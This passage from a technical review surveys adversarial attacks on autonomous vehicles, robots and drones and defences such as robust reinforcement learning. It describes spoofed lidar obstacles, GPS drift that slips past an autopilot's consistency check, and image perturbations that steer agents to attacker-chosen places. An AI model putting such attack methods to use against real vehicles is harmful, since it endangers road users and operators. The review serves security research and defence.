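A false reading can stop a car or steer it off the road only if the error gets through all the software between the sensor and the controls. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones to find where errors get through and where they stop. For each attack, they drew a graph tracing the physical interference through errors in successive modules to an effect such as braking or a collision. Each step depends on conditions such as how precisely the attacker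 controls the error and how long it lasts.

For an attack to work, the car's perception system must first detect the false object as an obstacle, which did not happen with the false wall that Cao and colleagues created. A false object usually has to seem close to make a car brake hard, but a nearby object returns many lidar points and is therefore difficult to imitate. Zhang and colleagues judge that creating a false object less than five metres ahead remains hard against modern lidars and robust detectors.

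If an attacker hides an obstacle from the lidar, the camera may still detect it and the attack fails. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested with sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, so the success rates of the other 55 probably overstate the danger to a car with several kinds of sensor. But a false lidar reading can still mislead a car with sensor fusion if the combined result depends more on the lidar than on the camera, and D-SLAMSpoof misled two programs that already used inertial data.

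After fusion, most driving software tracks objects over time so that a car does not vanish when a single detection is missed. If an attack succeeds in 75% of scans, a false obstacle appears in three scans out of four, and the tracker may fill the gaps and treat it as permanent. A hidden obstacle still shows up in one scan out of four, which may be enough for the tracker to keep it. Hiding an obstacle therefore needs a higher success rate than adding one, so Cao and colleagues' 75% for adding and Sato and colleagues' 96% for hiding do not show that hiding is easier.

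The next module predicts where other road users are heading. It can enlarge errors, so a small mistake in a car's position may lead it to predict a collision a few seconds ahead. But Zhang and colleagues also found safeguards in real systems that simplified research set-ups leave out. Apollo smooths the measured paths before making predictions. It also uses its neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and makes no prediction for objects that barely move. According to Zhang and colleagues, this last rule would stop a published attack that relied on a parked car seeming to move.

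In the planning module, some errors lead almost directly to a wrong movement. A false obstacle ahead makes the car stop, a missed one can cause a collision, and a false position can take the car off the road. Other errors, such as a misread sign or a delayed detection, cause harm only in particular traffic situations. Researchers often set up those situations deliberately, so a high success rate in these tests is weak evidence of how often the same error would cause harm on an ordinary drive.

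The graphs are qualitative. They show a path from sensor to collision, but not how likely an error is to follow it. Fifteen specialists in vehicle security each reviewed the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues also left end-to-end driving out of their review. Their findings on fusion and tracking would therefore apply to an RL policy in the planning module of an ordinary vehicle, but not to a policy that takes the sensor data directly.

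## Steering a trained policy to a place the attacker chooses

An attacker can make a car fail at its task by making it brake for an obstacle that is not there, but stealing its cargo requires making it drive to a place the attacker chooses. Clark and colleagues sent their robot onto wrong routes, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they chose where it ended up. Other researchers have tried to choose the destination, mostly in video games and simulators.

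### Failing and being steered

The difference is easiest to state in terms of reward. Let $r^O$ be the original reward, which the policy learned to collect, and $r^A$ a reward that the attacker makes up, such as 10 for arriving at the attacker's address. An untargeted attacker picks perturbations $\delta$ within the bound $\varepsilon$ to minimise the policy's own return:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r^O_t\right]$$

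In a targeted attack, the attacker picks them to make the other return as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r^A_t\right]$$

The untargeted attack is the special case where $r^A = -r^O$. In practice it is usually much easier than steering the vehicle to a chosen place, because there are many ways to fail. On a delivery route with six junctions and three exits at each, a vehicle can make 729 different sequences of turns. Only a few lead to the attacker's address, while nearly all miss the correct one, so one wrong turn may be enough to spoil the delivery.

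How much the attacker can do depends on which actions false readings can bring about. For a true observation $o$, these form a set:

$$A_\varepsilon(o) = \{\pi(o+\delta) : \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\}$$

If this set contains every action at every step, the attacker can drive the vehicle anywhere it is physically able to go, and it no longer matters what the policy learned to do. If it contains only the action that the policy would have taken anyway, the attacker can do nothing. He and Mori's racing driver was probably close to that, since the errors they tried rarely changed its steering. At the junction in the earlier example, a false obstacle brings out a right turn, but no reading will make a table-based policy reverse out of the junction unless reversing was sometimes the best action in training. (A neural network is less predictable here, because a strange input can bring out an action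 that no sensible situation would.)

### Luring game agents to a chosen state

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried both kinds of attack on the same agents. They used five Atari video games and agents trained with deep RL, some with a deep Q-network and others with A3C, an actor-critic method. The attacker altered the screen images that the agents received.

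In the untargeted attack, false images in only a quarter of the time steps cut the agents' scores as much as false images in every step, because most moments in a game do not matter much. In Pong, a bat-and-ball game, a wrong move is harmless while the ball is far away but damaging when the ball is about to arrive, so an attacker who picks the right moments needs to falsify few images.

For the targeted version, which Lin and colleagues call the "enchanting attack", the attacker also has to know which actions lead to the chosen state. They trained a separate model to predict how the game would develop, and replanned after every step in case the agent had not done what they wanted. In three of the five games, the agent reached the chosen state more than 70% of the time when that state was up to about 40 steps away. The attack did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where several enemies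 move at random and the prediction model was less accurate. A road with other traffic is presumably more like those two games than like Pong.

Two limitations weaken this result. Lin and colleagues generated the target states by letting the agent take random actions from a saved point and recording where it ended up, so the targets were all reachable but were not places an attacker would particularly want. They also tested each distance from only ten starting points in a game. If they made one attempt from each, 70% is seven successes out of ten, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

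Lin and colleagues suggest that the same tactic could make a self-driving car hit a particular obstacle. They did not test this.

### A stolen delivery, and a game of Pong

*Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) describes a hypothetical self-driving vehicle that has learned to carry goods from a seaport to a sorting centre. An attacker perturbs its sensor readings over the whole trip, and the vehicle delivers the goods to the attacker's property, although its policy network is unaltered. The example appears in the introduction as motivation, and the researchers did not build or simulate such a vehicle.

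Tretschk and colleagues tested their attack on Pong. The original reward was 1 point for getting the ball past the opponent and −1 for missing it. The attacker's reward was 1 point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not the opponent was there to return it. The two rewards call for different play, and agents that the team trained from scratch on the attacker's reward were good at earning it but bad at winning.

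Tretschk and colleagues attacked eight deep Q-networks that had learned to win, three from OpenAI and five they had trained themselves. Each network played 40,000 frames from each of five random starting points. Without the attack, the networks sent the ball to the middle fifth about 100 times, by accident. Under attack, they did so about as often as agents trained only to do that. The changes to the screen were strong enough for a person to see, but would not have disturbed a human player.

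Tretschk and colleagues compared their attack with an older method that chooses an action at each step and tries to force the agent to take it. The new attack worked on both groups of agents they tested, but the older method did not always force its chosen action often enough to match it. Against their own five agents, the older method forced that action in 86% to 95% of steps and did about as well as the new attack. Against the three OpenAI agents, it did so in only 49% to 61% of steps and scored far fewer points. The OpenAI agents may have been more robust because they had trained on 200 million frames, compared with 80 million for the others.

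Tretschk and colleagues list five assumptions:

- The attacker has white-box access to the policy while preparing the attack.
- The attacker can alter everything the policy receives as input, by hacking the sensors or changing the surroundings.
- The attacker has enough computing power to prepare the attack.
- The attacker can practise in the same environment in which the policy was trained.
- The policy does not change afterwards. If the owner updates it, the attacker has to start again.

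The computing power is cheap by now, and the last assumption is realistic for a fleet that gets an update every few weeks. White-box access is harder to judge. A stranger has no obvious way to get it, but if every vehicle in a fleet runs the same policy, a single stolen or resold vehicle might be enough. (Someone who could reach the policy during its training might plant the diversion there, which is a different attack.)

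The Pong attack and the delivery to the port differ on the second and fourth assumptions. In Pong, the policy sees only one small image, and the attacker controlled all of it in every frame. A delivery vehicle has several sensors, and the spoofing attacks on real vehicles changed part of what one of them reported. Practising in the same environment is easy with a game that anyone can download. For the delivery, the attacker would need a simulator that matches the roads, the traffic and the vehicle closely enough for the false readings to work on the first real try.

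The attacker's reward in Pong was also unusually easy to earn, because every rally offered a chance to score and the agents already scored by accident. A vehicle trained to drive from a port to a sorting centre never reaches the attacker's property by accident, and the attacker receives a reward only once, at the end.

Later work has moved beyond games. In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) perturbed the observations of simulated robot arms that had learned tasks such as opening a window or turning a tap. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make an arm move an object to within five centimetres of a spot far from the intended one. In another, the attacker tried to make an arm do the opposite of its learned task, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The attack's success rate ranged from 72.5% to 99% across 16 tests. Random changes to the observations succeeded at most 5.5%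 of the time, and never in most tests.

Bai and colleagues also adapted two older methods, both built to reduce a victim's reward, to the new goals. These usually did much worse than the new method, and one never exceeded a 5% success rate in moving an object to the chosen spot, even when given the exact reward for doing so. So a method that is good at making a policy fail can be nearly useless for steering it. The new method's results varied a lot in some tasks, with an average of 72.5% and a standard deviation of 40 points in one window task. As in Pong, the attacker changed the observations directly, inside the simulation.

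### A pattern beside the track

The attacks on games and robot arms all assume that the attacker can rewrite the policy's input. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. Its attacker places an object with a grey pattern next to the track, like a billboard, without tampering with the car or its data.

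The attacked driving policy was trained with an actor-critic method in CarRacing, a simple simulator that gives the policy a view of the car and track from above. Buddareddygari and colleagues tested the attack on a straight stretch, a left bend and a right bend. For each one, they specified a target image of where the car should end up, for example off the road on the right, and gave the attack 25 time steps to get it there. For comparison, they put random patterns on the same object.

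The car barely reacted to the random patterns. With the designed patterns, it left its normal path in all three scenarios and reached the target location, but it didn't end up facing the right way. On the straight stretch, for instance, it went only partly off the road instead of completely off. The table gives the change in the reward the car collected during the attack.

| Stretch of track | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
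|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0% | −17.7% |
| Left bend | 0% | −32.3% |
| Right bend | −10.7% | −32.2% |

These losses are modest, but the car was still where the attacker wanted it. This is another sign that lost reward is a poor measure of a targeted attack.

One unchanging object could do this even though it had to work from every angle and distance at which the car saw it, whereas the attacker in Pong could send a new false image in every frame. The object stopped working once it left the car's view. When Buddareddygari and colleagues extended the attack from 25 to 30 steps, the car passed the object before the end and the match with the target got worse. Moving the object towards the track did not weaken the attack, but moving it away, so that the car saw only part of it, did.

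The pattern was conspicuous, since its bound was 0.9 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which allowed almost any shade. With a bound of 0.1, the pattern changed the car's actions about as little as a random one did. This attack is therefore closer to a spoofed obstacle than to a tiny perturbation.

The attacker still needs white-box access to the policy, as Buddareddygari and colleagues acknowledge, and a model of how the car and the track behave. They consider the model a reasonable assumption because anyone can collect data by driving along a public road. They prepared each pattern for one stretch of track and one starting position, with no other cars around.

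The policy also sees the scene from above, a view that Buddareddygari and colleagues compare to simplified lidar data. Lidar points are often turned into a picture from above, but a grey pattern on a board would not appear in it as a grey pattern, because lidar mainly measures where the board is and only secondarily how bright it is. A car with a front camera would see the pattern, but at a slant, growing as the car approached and changing with the light. The researchers leave three-dimensional views and other traffic to future work.

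### A drone with a false position

In the experiments so far, the attacker had to find inputs that a particular network would react to. An attacker can mislead a vehicle heading for a destination much more simply by falsifying its position, as the roadside lasers did. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, tried this on a simulated drone with a deep RL policy, but they aimed to make it collide rather than to bring it to a chosen destination.

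The policy was trained to fly a drone to a destination without a map while avoiding obstacles. The training method was TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous actions that learns two value estimates and uses the lower one to avoid overestimation. The policy's inputs were a depth image, in which each pixel is a distance, and the distance and direction of the destination. Its outputs were a speed and a change of heading. The drone calculated the distance and direction of the destination from its own estimated position, which depended on GPS. The depth image did not depend on GPS and stayed correct throughout the attack.

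Jung and colleagues argue that the drone's design weakens the protection a correct depth image might give against a false position. A single network handles both navigation and obstacle avoidance, so how the drone reacts to a wall depends on its estimate of where the destination is. Suppose a drone is 30 metres from a wall and its destination is 80 metres away, behind the wall. It should go around. If a false position makes the destination seem only 20 metres away, the destination appears to lie in front of the wall. The obstacle avoidance still works, but flying straight on now appears correct.

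Jung and colleagues also suspect that the position has too much influence. In the common design they attacked, the network condenses the depth image and then adds the few numbers about the destination near the end, where they can strongly affect the output. This is plausible, but they did not try another design to test it.

Jung and colleagues ran two versions of the attack. In one, the attacker knew the policy and what the drone's camera saw, and could report any position. The drone left its path and hit an obstacle, while without the attack it flew accurately to its destination. They acknowledge that such an attacker is hard to realise.

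In the other version, the attacker had to get past the drone's autopilot, PX4, a common open-source system that compares each GPS reading with its prediction and ignores readings that differ too much. The attacker therefore has to move the false position away from the true one gradually. In a simulation of PX4, the estimated position was nearly 40 metres off after about 35 seconds, and the autopilot had not rejected the false readings.

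Jung and colleagues then returned to the simulated drone with the RL policy and limited the attacker to the same rate of drift. An obstacle stood 100 metres away. The destination was 150 metres away, directly behind the obstacle in one flight and 30 metres to the side in another. The drone hit the obstacle both times. Jung and colleagues don't report the number of runs or a success rate, so these flights show that the collision can happen but little about how often it would.

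Jung and colleagues had difficulty connecting the RL policy to the autopilot, so they never ran the two together. They measured the drift in one simulator and assumed it in the other. A real autopilot would meanwhile also be reacting to the drone's movements. Jung and colleagues also assume that the attacker can measure the drone's true position precisely throughout the flight, with radar or by sight. They write that the attacker needs to know nothing else, but their method also depends on where the drone is going, which an outsider would have to find out or guess.

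For diverting a delivery, though, the false position may matter more than the RL policy. As with a falsified lidar position, a drone whose position reading is 40 metres east of its true position will finish 40 metres west of its destination, however good its policy is. The attacker needs no access to the policy to do this, as *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) also notes in discussing constant position errors. That study distinguishes such an error from the small, calculated perturbations used to make policies more robust, because it is large and does not depend on the policy's internals. Jung and colleagues note that earlier studies of GPS spoofing mostly dealt with drones on simple missions, such as flying to a fixed point.

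### How near this comes to a real delivery

The results that look most like a stolen delivery are from 2026, and none of them is about a policy presented as RL.

In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) attacked robots that had learned by copying recorded demonstrations (imitation learning) instead of by collecting rewards. Four researchers each steered a robot towards a target that only they could see, by switching between prepared alterations of its camera image. They succeeded in all 40 trials with a simulated delivery drone and all 40 with a small real robot indoors. When the researchers stopped, the robot went back to its own task, as Clark and colleagues' robot had done. Yin and colleagues had white-box access, and even with the real robot they altered the images digitally and did not change anything in the room.

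They also tried the more obvious approach of making the robot act as if its goal had moved, which failed in all 160 trials. They looked into why in one of the tasks, and found that the robot could not reach a different goal even when the goal really had moved, because it had learned to reach only one destination. They succeeded by pushing the robot left, right, forwards or backwards while a person decided where it should go. If this carries over to RL, making the port vehicle act as if its goal were the attacker's property is unlikely to work, because a policy trained on one route may be unable to get there. The attacker would have to steer the vehicle there, decision by decision.

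Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, steered cars in a driving simulator towards destinations the attacker chose. The attacker's vehicle drove ahead of the victim and showed changing images on a screen at its rear. The attacker did not touch the victim's data or know its planned route. They tested two camera-driven models on 39 routes each. Both models ended up within six metres of the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of them, mostly without breaking traffic rules.

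The routes were short, however, and the attack succeeded less often on the longer ones. Across both models, it succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one junction, 23 of 26 with two, and 20 of 26 with three. Sun and colleagues explain that the victim keeps trying to return to its own route, so the attacker may lose control of it at each junction. If the success rate kept falling at that pace, it would be around 40% for ten junctions, and a trip across a town often has more. This is a rough guess from few routes, and some of the failures were simulator crashes. The attack also failed in heavy rain and in one case of low sun, when reflections changed the colours on the screen.

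Sun and colleagues tested only steering on real hardware, using a small model car indoors that was supposed to go straight. The images made it turn left and right as intended. This shows that a picture on a real screen can influence a model through a real camera, but the car was not following a route from which it could be diverted.

The evidence for RL policies comes only from games and simulators. Lin and colleagues and Tretschk and colleagues showed that an attacker with full control of the input can give an agent a new goal in games. Buddareddygari and colleagues showed that an object in the surroundings can do this for 25 steps in a simple simulator. Jung and colleagues got a simulated autopilot to accept a false position, but they aimed for a crash. None of these experiments steered an RL-controlled vehicle along anything like a delivery route to a destination the attacker chose. Apart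 from a false GPS position, every method that steered an RL policy required access to its internals.

The difference between RL controllers and the camera-driven models that Sun and colleagues tested probably offers little reassurance, since both are vulnerable to unusual images and both run in a closed loop. A delivery company can take more reassurance from the fact that a camera attack leaves the other sensors unaffected. If a car follows the wrong vehicle across town, its satellite position still shows it leaving its planned route, and a simple alarm could compare the position with the route. Sun and colleagues recommend checks of this kind across cameras, maps, satellite positioning and inertial sensors.

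## Simulated driving policies under worst-case sensor errors

Most research on attacks against RL driving policies assumes that the attacker wants a crash and does not care where the vehicle ends up. In a simulator, researchers can change any number that a policy receives. They limit how wrong each number may be, search for the most harmful errors within that limit and count the collisions. Some then train policies to withstand such errors, and this works well in the simulator. It is less clear whether the training would make a real vehicle any safer from a physical attack, such as a roadside laser aimed at its sensors.

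### A false observation and a true state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of the RL loop, and write $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They add an adversary $\nu$, which replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, before the policy sees it:

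$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s)), \qquad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, a)$$

The policy chooses its action based on the false state, but the action takes effect in the true state. This is called a state-adversarial Markov decision process. For example, a car might plan its route from a slightly wrong GPS position. The route would be safe from the reported position, but from the car's real position it runs into a wall.

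If the adversary could report anything at all, the problem would become trivial, so each state $s$ has a set $B(s)$ of permitted false reports. In the experiments this set is

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

$\|\cdot\|_\infty$ denotes the largest change to any single number, so every number in the observation may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. In this model, the adversary and the policy have no memory, so the false report depends only on the current state and the action only on the current report.

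A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), notes that "robust" RL has a different meaning in other work. There, it means that a policy copes with an environment that behaves differently from the one it trained in, for instance with a heavier vehicle. That policy still sees the true state, so there is no particular reason to expect it to cope with false readings.

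### The worst attacker and the missing best policy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that every fixed policy has a worst attacker, and that this attacker never needs to act at random. The proof looks at the loop from the attacker's side. The attacker sees the true state, its "action" is the choice of a false report, and its reward is the vehicle's reward with a minus sign. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, and those always have a best policy that involves no chance (under standard conditions). The damage also follows a formula much like the one for Q-values, with a minimum over false reports where Q-learning has a maximum over actions:

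$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

Finding the worst attacker is thus itself an RL problem, and the more recent driving studies use RL to train their simulated attackers.

The defender is worse off, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues show with a three-state example. In each state, a policy can either stay or move to the next state, with state 3 leading back to state 1. Moving out of state 1 earns a reward of 1, as does staying in state 2 or state 3, and all other actions earn nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that leaves state 1 and then stays put earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100.

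The adversary can now report any state as any other. In state 1, it reports state 2, so the policy stays and earns nothing. In state 2 or 3, it reports state 1, so the policy moves on and again earns nothing. The table gives the value of four policies under the worst attacker.

| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Starting in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
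| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin-tossing policy earns 50 with or without an attacker because it ignores its observations. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but under attack every deterministic policy here does worse than coin-tossing from at least one starting state.

The example also has no best policy, meaning one that matches or beats every other policy from every starting state. To earn 100 from state 2, a policy has to stay there whatever the adversary reports. But that policy also stays in state 1 and earns nothing there, where the coin would have earned 50.

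An engineer can still look for the policy that does best from a particular starting point, or on average over many. The proof covers only policies without memory, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues leave open what a policy could do with its earlier observations. For example, if the road was empty half a second ago, a policy with memory might treat a car that suddenly appears ten metres ahead as a possible false reading.

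They also limit the damage that the worst attacker can do:

$$\max_s\left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}_\pi(s)\right] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s), \pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

$V_\pi$ is the policy's value without an attacker, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ measures how differently the policy acts on the true and the false report, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If a policy acts almost the same on all permitted reports, it can't lose much value.

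However, the bound is a weak guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum reward of 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802. No policy in the example can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when $D_{TV}$ is below about 0.005. It is useful for identifying what to train for, namely a policy whose actions barely change when its sensor readings change slightly.

### Learning to drive against an opponent

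Adversarial training prepares a policy to withstand attacks by training it against a simulated attacker. An early example for driving is *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2018), in which an attacker feeds false data to a car's sensors to disturb the spacing between vehicles. The car learns to keep the spacing close to its safe value while the attacker learns to push it away.

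The obvious defence, falsifying readings during training and otherwise training as usual, can fail badly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried it on simulated walking bodies. An ordinary PPO policy for a two-legged walker scored about 4,620, while one trained under attack for half of its steps scored −11, even when nobody attacked it. They had more success when they added a training penalty for every large change of action within $B(s)$, as their bound suggests. On a simulated humanoid, the strongest attack cut an ordinary policy's score from 5,271 to 884, but cut the penalised policy's score only from 6,624 to 6,074.

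The penalty did not always work so well. On a one-legged hopper, the score with the better of its two versions still fell from 3,523 to 1,403 under attack. The size of the drop also depends heavily on the choice of attack. With the same $\varepsilon$ throughout, an ordinary hopper policy scored 3,168 undisturbed, 2,915 with random errors, 1,799 under an older attack and 734 under the strongest one, so surviving a weak attack is little evidence that a policy is robust.

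*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports that a training opponent only partly opposed to the car produced more meaningful disturbances than a fully opposed one, and that the resulting policy drove more efficiently with fewer collisions. *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Yang and colleagues) describes a lane-changing policy trained against worst-case observations to handle both ordinary perception errors and attacks. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle in Noisy Highway Environments* (Lin, Nie and Hou, 2025) describes training several cars at once while gradually increasing the noise.

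### A left turn across traffic

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on the choice of opponent. The experiments use one scene in the traffic simulator SUMO, an unprotected left turn, in which a car has to cross other traffic without a signal that gives it priority. The policy receives the car's own speed and heading, and the distance, direction and velocity of the nearest vehicle in each of six directions (front, rear, and ahead and behind on each side). It controls only acceleration and braking, and the top speed is 54 km/h.

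At each step, the car's reward is its speed as a fraction of the top speed, minus 1 if it crashes. An attacker who only wants to minimise this reward can do so by making the car crawl, which is a nuisance but not a danger. Earlier work usually gave the attacker this goal, making the problem a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Fan, Wei and colleagues instead gave the attacker a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, which makes the game general-sum because the two rewards no longer cancel out. Their attacker also plans over many steps, since several small errors can add up to a crash.

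IGCARL puts two constraints on the policy during training. The policy's actions on true readings must be safe according to the attacker's estimate of collision risk, and its actions on false readings must stay close to those on true ones. The second constraint resembles the penalty of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of 200 test runs in which the car completed the turn without a collision.

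| Policy | No attack | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 41.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| SAC | 100.0 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| TD3 | 74.4 | 57.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| SAC-Lag | 100.0 | 98.5 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| FNI | 100.0 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 7.0 |
| DARRL | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| IGCARL | 100.0 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

PPO, SAC and TD3 are standard methods. SAC-Lag and FNI add safety measures but no attacker, and DARRL is an earlier form of adversarial training whose attacker plans only one step ahead. All three standard policies fell below 10% at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Fan, Wei and colleagues write that all three started above 90%, but by their own figures TD3 started at 74%.

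The safety measures hardly helped at the largest errors, which suggests that a policy can learn to avoid real dangers and still have no defence against false sensor readings. Training against an attacker helped a great deal. IGCARL's reported gain of 27.9% over DARRL is relative, and the absolute difference is 19 percentage points. At the smallest errors, ordinary SAC did at least as well as IGCARL.

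Both adversarially trained policies did better at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ than at $\varepsilon = 0.03$. A single policy can't do better against the worst attacker at the larger limit, because that attacker can also use every smaller error. If the same policies were tested at both limits, the simulated attacker missed better attacks at 0.05, and the 87.2% success rate is too optimistic. If Fan, Wei and colleagues trained a separate policy for each limit, the figures are consistent, but the policy trained against small errors is oddly weaker than the one trained against large errors. Either way, the 87.2% was measured against one trained attacker, and the worst attacker could lower it.

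A policy can respond smoothly to small sensor errors and still drive badly. When Fan, Wei and colleagues applied small errors at single moments, TD3's actions changed less than those of the other rival policies, but over a whole run TD3 was among the worst. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$ it crashed in 45% of runs and completed the turn in 3%. In the remaining half or so, it presumably never got across.

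Without an attack, the robust policy, IGCARL, averaged 12.57 metres per second, against 13.12 for the fastest policy. It was therefore only about 4% slower, although the paper's text gives the difference as 2.5%.

### Errors at a few critical moments

An attack doesn't have to be constant to cause a crash, as Lin, Hong and colleagues had already found for lowering scores in video games. In the same left-turn scene, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, attacked a PPO policy that crashed in 10% of runs when undisturbed. It crashed in 95% to 98% of runs with false readings at every step, and in 96% with false readings at only two or three well-chosen steps. When they let the attacker overwrite the car's acceleration directly, collision rates across four kinds of policy were 94% to 100%, so well-timed false readings worked nearly as well as direct control.

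In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a defence around such moments. Their attacker may falsify readings at no more than five of a run's 30 steps, and it learns which steps to choose. This leaves few attacked moments in the training data, so the researchers store them separately and make them half of every training batch. As before, the policy has to act alike on true and false readings, but only at the attacked moments. They call the method criticality-aware robust RL (CARRL), an abbreviation also used for an unrelated method for certified action choice.

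The scene is again the left turn in SUMO. Wei and colleagues trained each kind of policy five times and tested each trained policy in 500 runs. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for their policy, for SAC-Lag (the strongest competing policy under attack) and for PPO.

| Largest error | Criticality-aware policy | SAC-Lag | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100.0 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
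| $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | 96.3 | 68.0 | 17.8 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 95.6 | 48.2 | 12.7 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.07$ | 61.3 | 38.7 | 10.0 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.07$, Wei and colleagues report 61.33% successes and 38.67% collisions for their policy and exactly the reverse for SAC-Lag, with the same spread of 0.29 for all four figures. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. Their policy would probably still lead after a correction, since DARRL, the next rival, had a success rate of only 34.8%.

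The drop from 95.6% to 61.3% between $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.07$ is more worrying. The policy withstands errors almost perfectly up to some size and then quickly gets worse, so its usefulness depends on whether real errors stay below that size.

The policy's performance in normal driving suffered more than IGCARL's. Without an attack, it averaged 10.98 metres per second, 15% slower than PPO's 12.97. Wei and colleagues consider this caution justified where safety is at stake. But a slower car has more time to react and needs less distance to stop, so part of the gain may come from the lower speed alone. None of the rival policies drove that slowly without an attack, and a comparison with an ordinary policy held to the same speed would settle the question.

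The criticality-aware policy was also cautious in a further test with false readings at every step. It had 26.83% fewer collisions than a version trained under constant attack, but also 6.5% fewer successes, so more of its runs must have ended with the car still waiting to cross.

The two sets of results are hard to compare, although the teams overlap and the scene is the same. Undisturbed SAC succeeded in 100% of runs in the IGCARL study and 89% in the later one, while undisturbed DARRL succeeded in 98.5% and 81.7%. The studies also used different attackers. Wei and colleagues cite IGCARL but did not compare their policy with it, so it remains open which of the two is more robust.

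*Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement* reports that attacks cut a driving policy's reward by 60% and more and that, as in another driving study, adversarial training made the policy more robust but lowered its overall performance.

### What ε means in metres

None of the left-turn studies gives a unit for $\varepsilon$. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, attacked the same kind of policy with limits from 0.05 to 0.1. They say these limits keep the errors "consistent with the dynamics of real-world environments", but don't say how large the errors are in metres.

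The driving policy in the criticality-aware study receives 26 numbers. Two describe the car itself, and the rest give the distance, direction, speed and direction of travel of each of six neighbours up to 200 metres away. Using a single error limit for metres, angles and speeds makes most sense if the researchers first scaled all the inputs to a similar range, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues did for their simulated walkers.

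| Input | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ if 1 stands for the largest value | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ without scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10 m (of 200 m) | 5 cm |
| Speed | 0.75 m/s (of 15 m/s) | 0.05 m/s |
| Direction | 18° (of 360°) | about 3° (in radians) |

These conversions are guesses, and the results mean very different things depending on which is right. If the inputs were unscaled, errors of a few centimetres, which are within the ordinary accuracy of a lidar, cut PPO's success rate from 100% to 1%. That would be alarming for any use of such a policy. If 0.05 means ten metres, the drop is unsurprising, because an oncoming car at 13 metres per second covers that distance in about 0.8 seconds, and a driver who misjudges a gap by that much will sometimes be hit.

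Scaled inputs seem more likely, because neural networks usually train better on them. If so, the robust policies are more impressive, since they completed most turns with distance readings that could be wrong by ten metres.

Random errors did far less harm than errors chosen by an attacker. When Fan, Wei and colleagues added random noise at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, IGCARL's actions never changed by more than 0.15, and DARRL's changed by more than 0.2 only a few times. They remark that such changes may only make the ride unpleasant. Ordinary sensor inaccuracy is therefore a much smaller problem than these success rates suggest.

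### Many small errors or a few large ones

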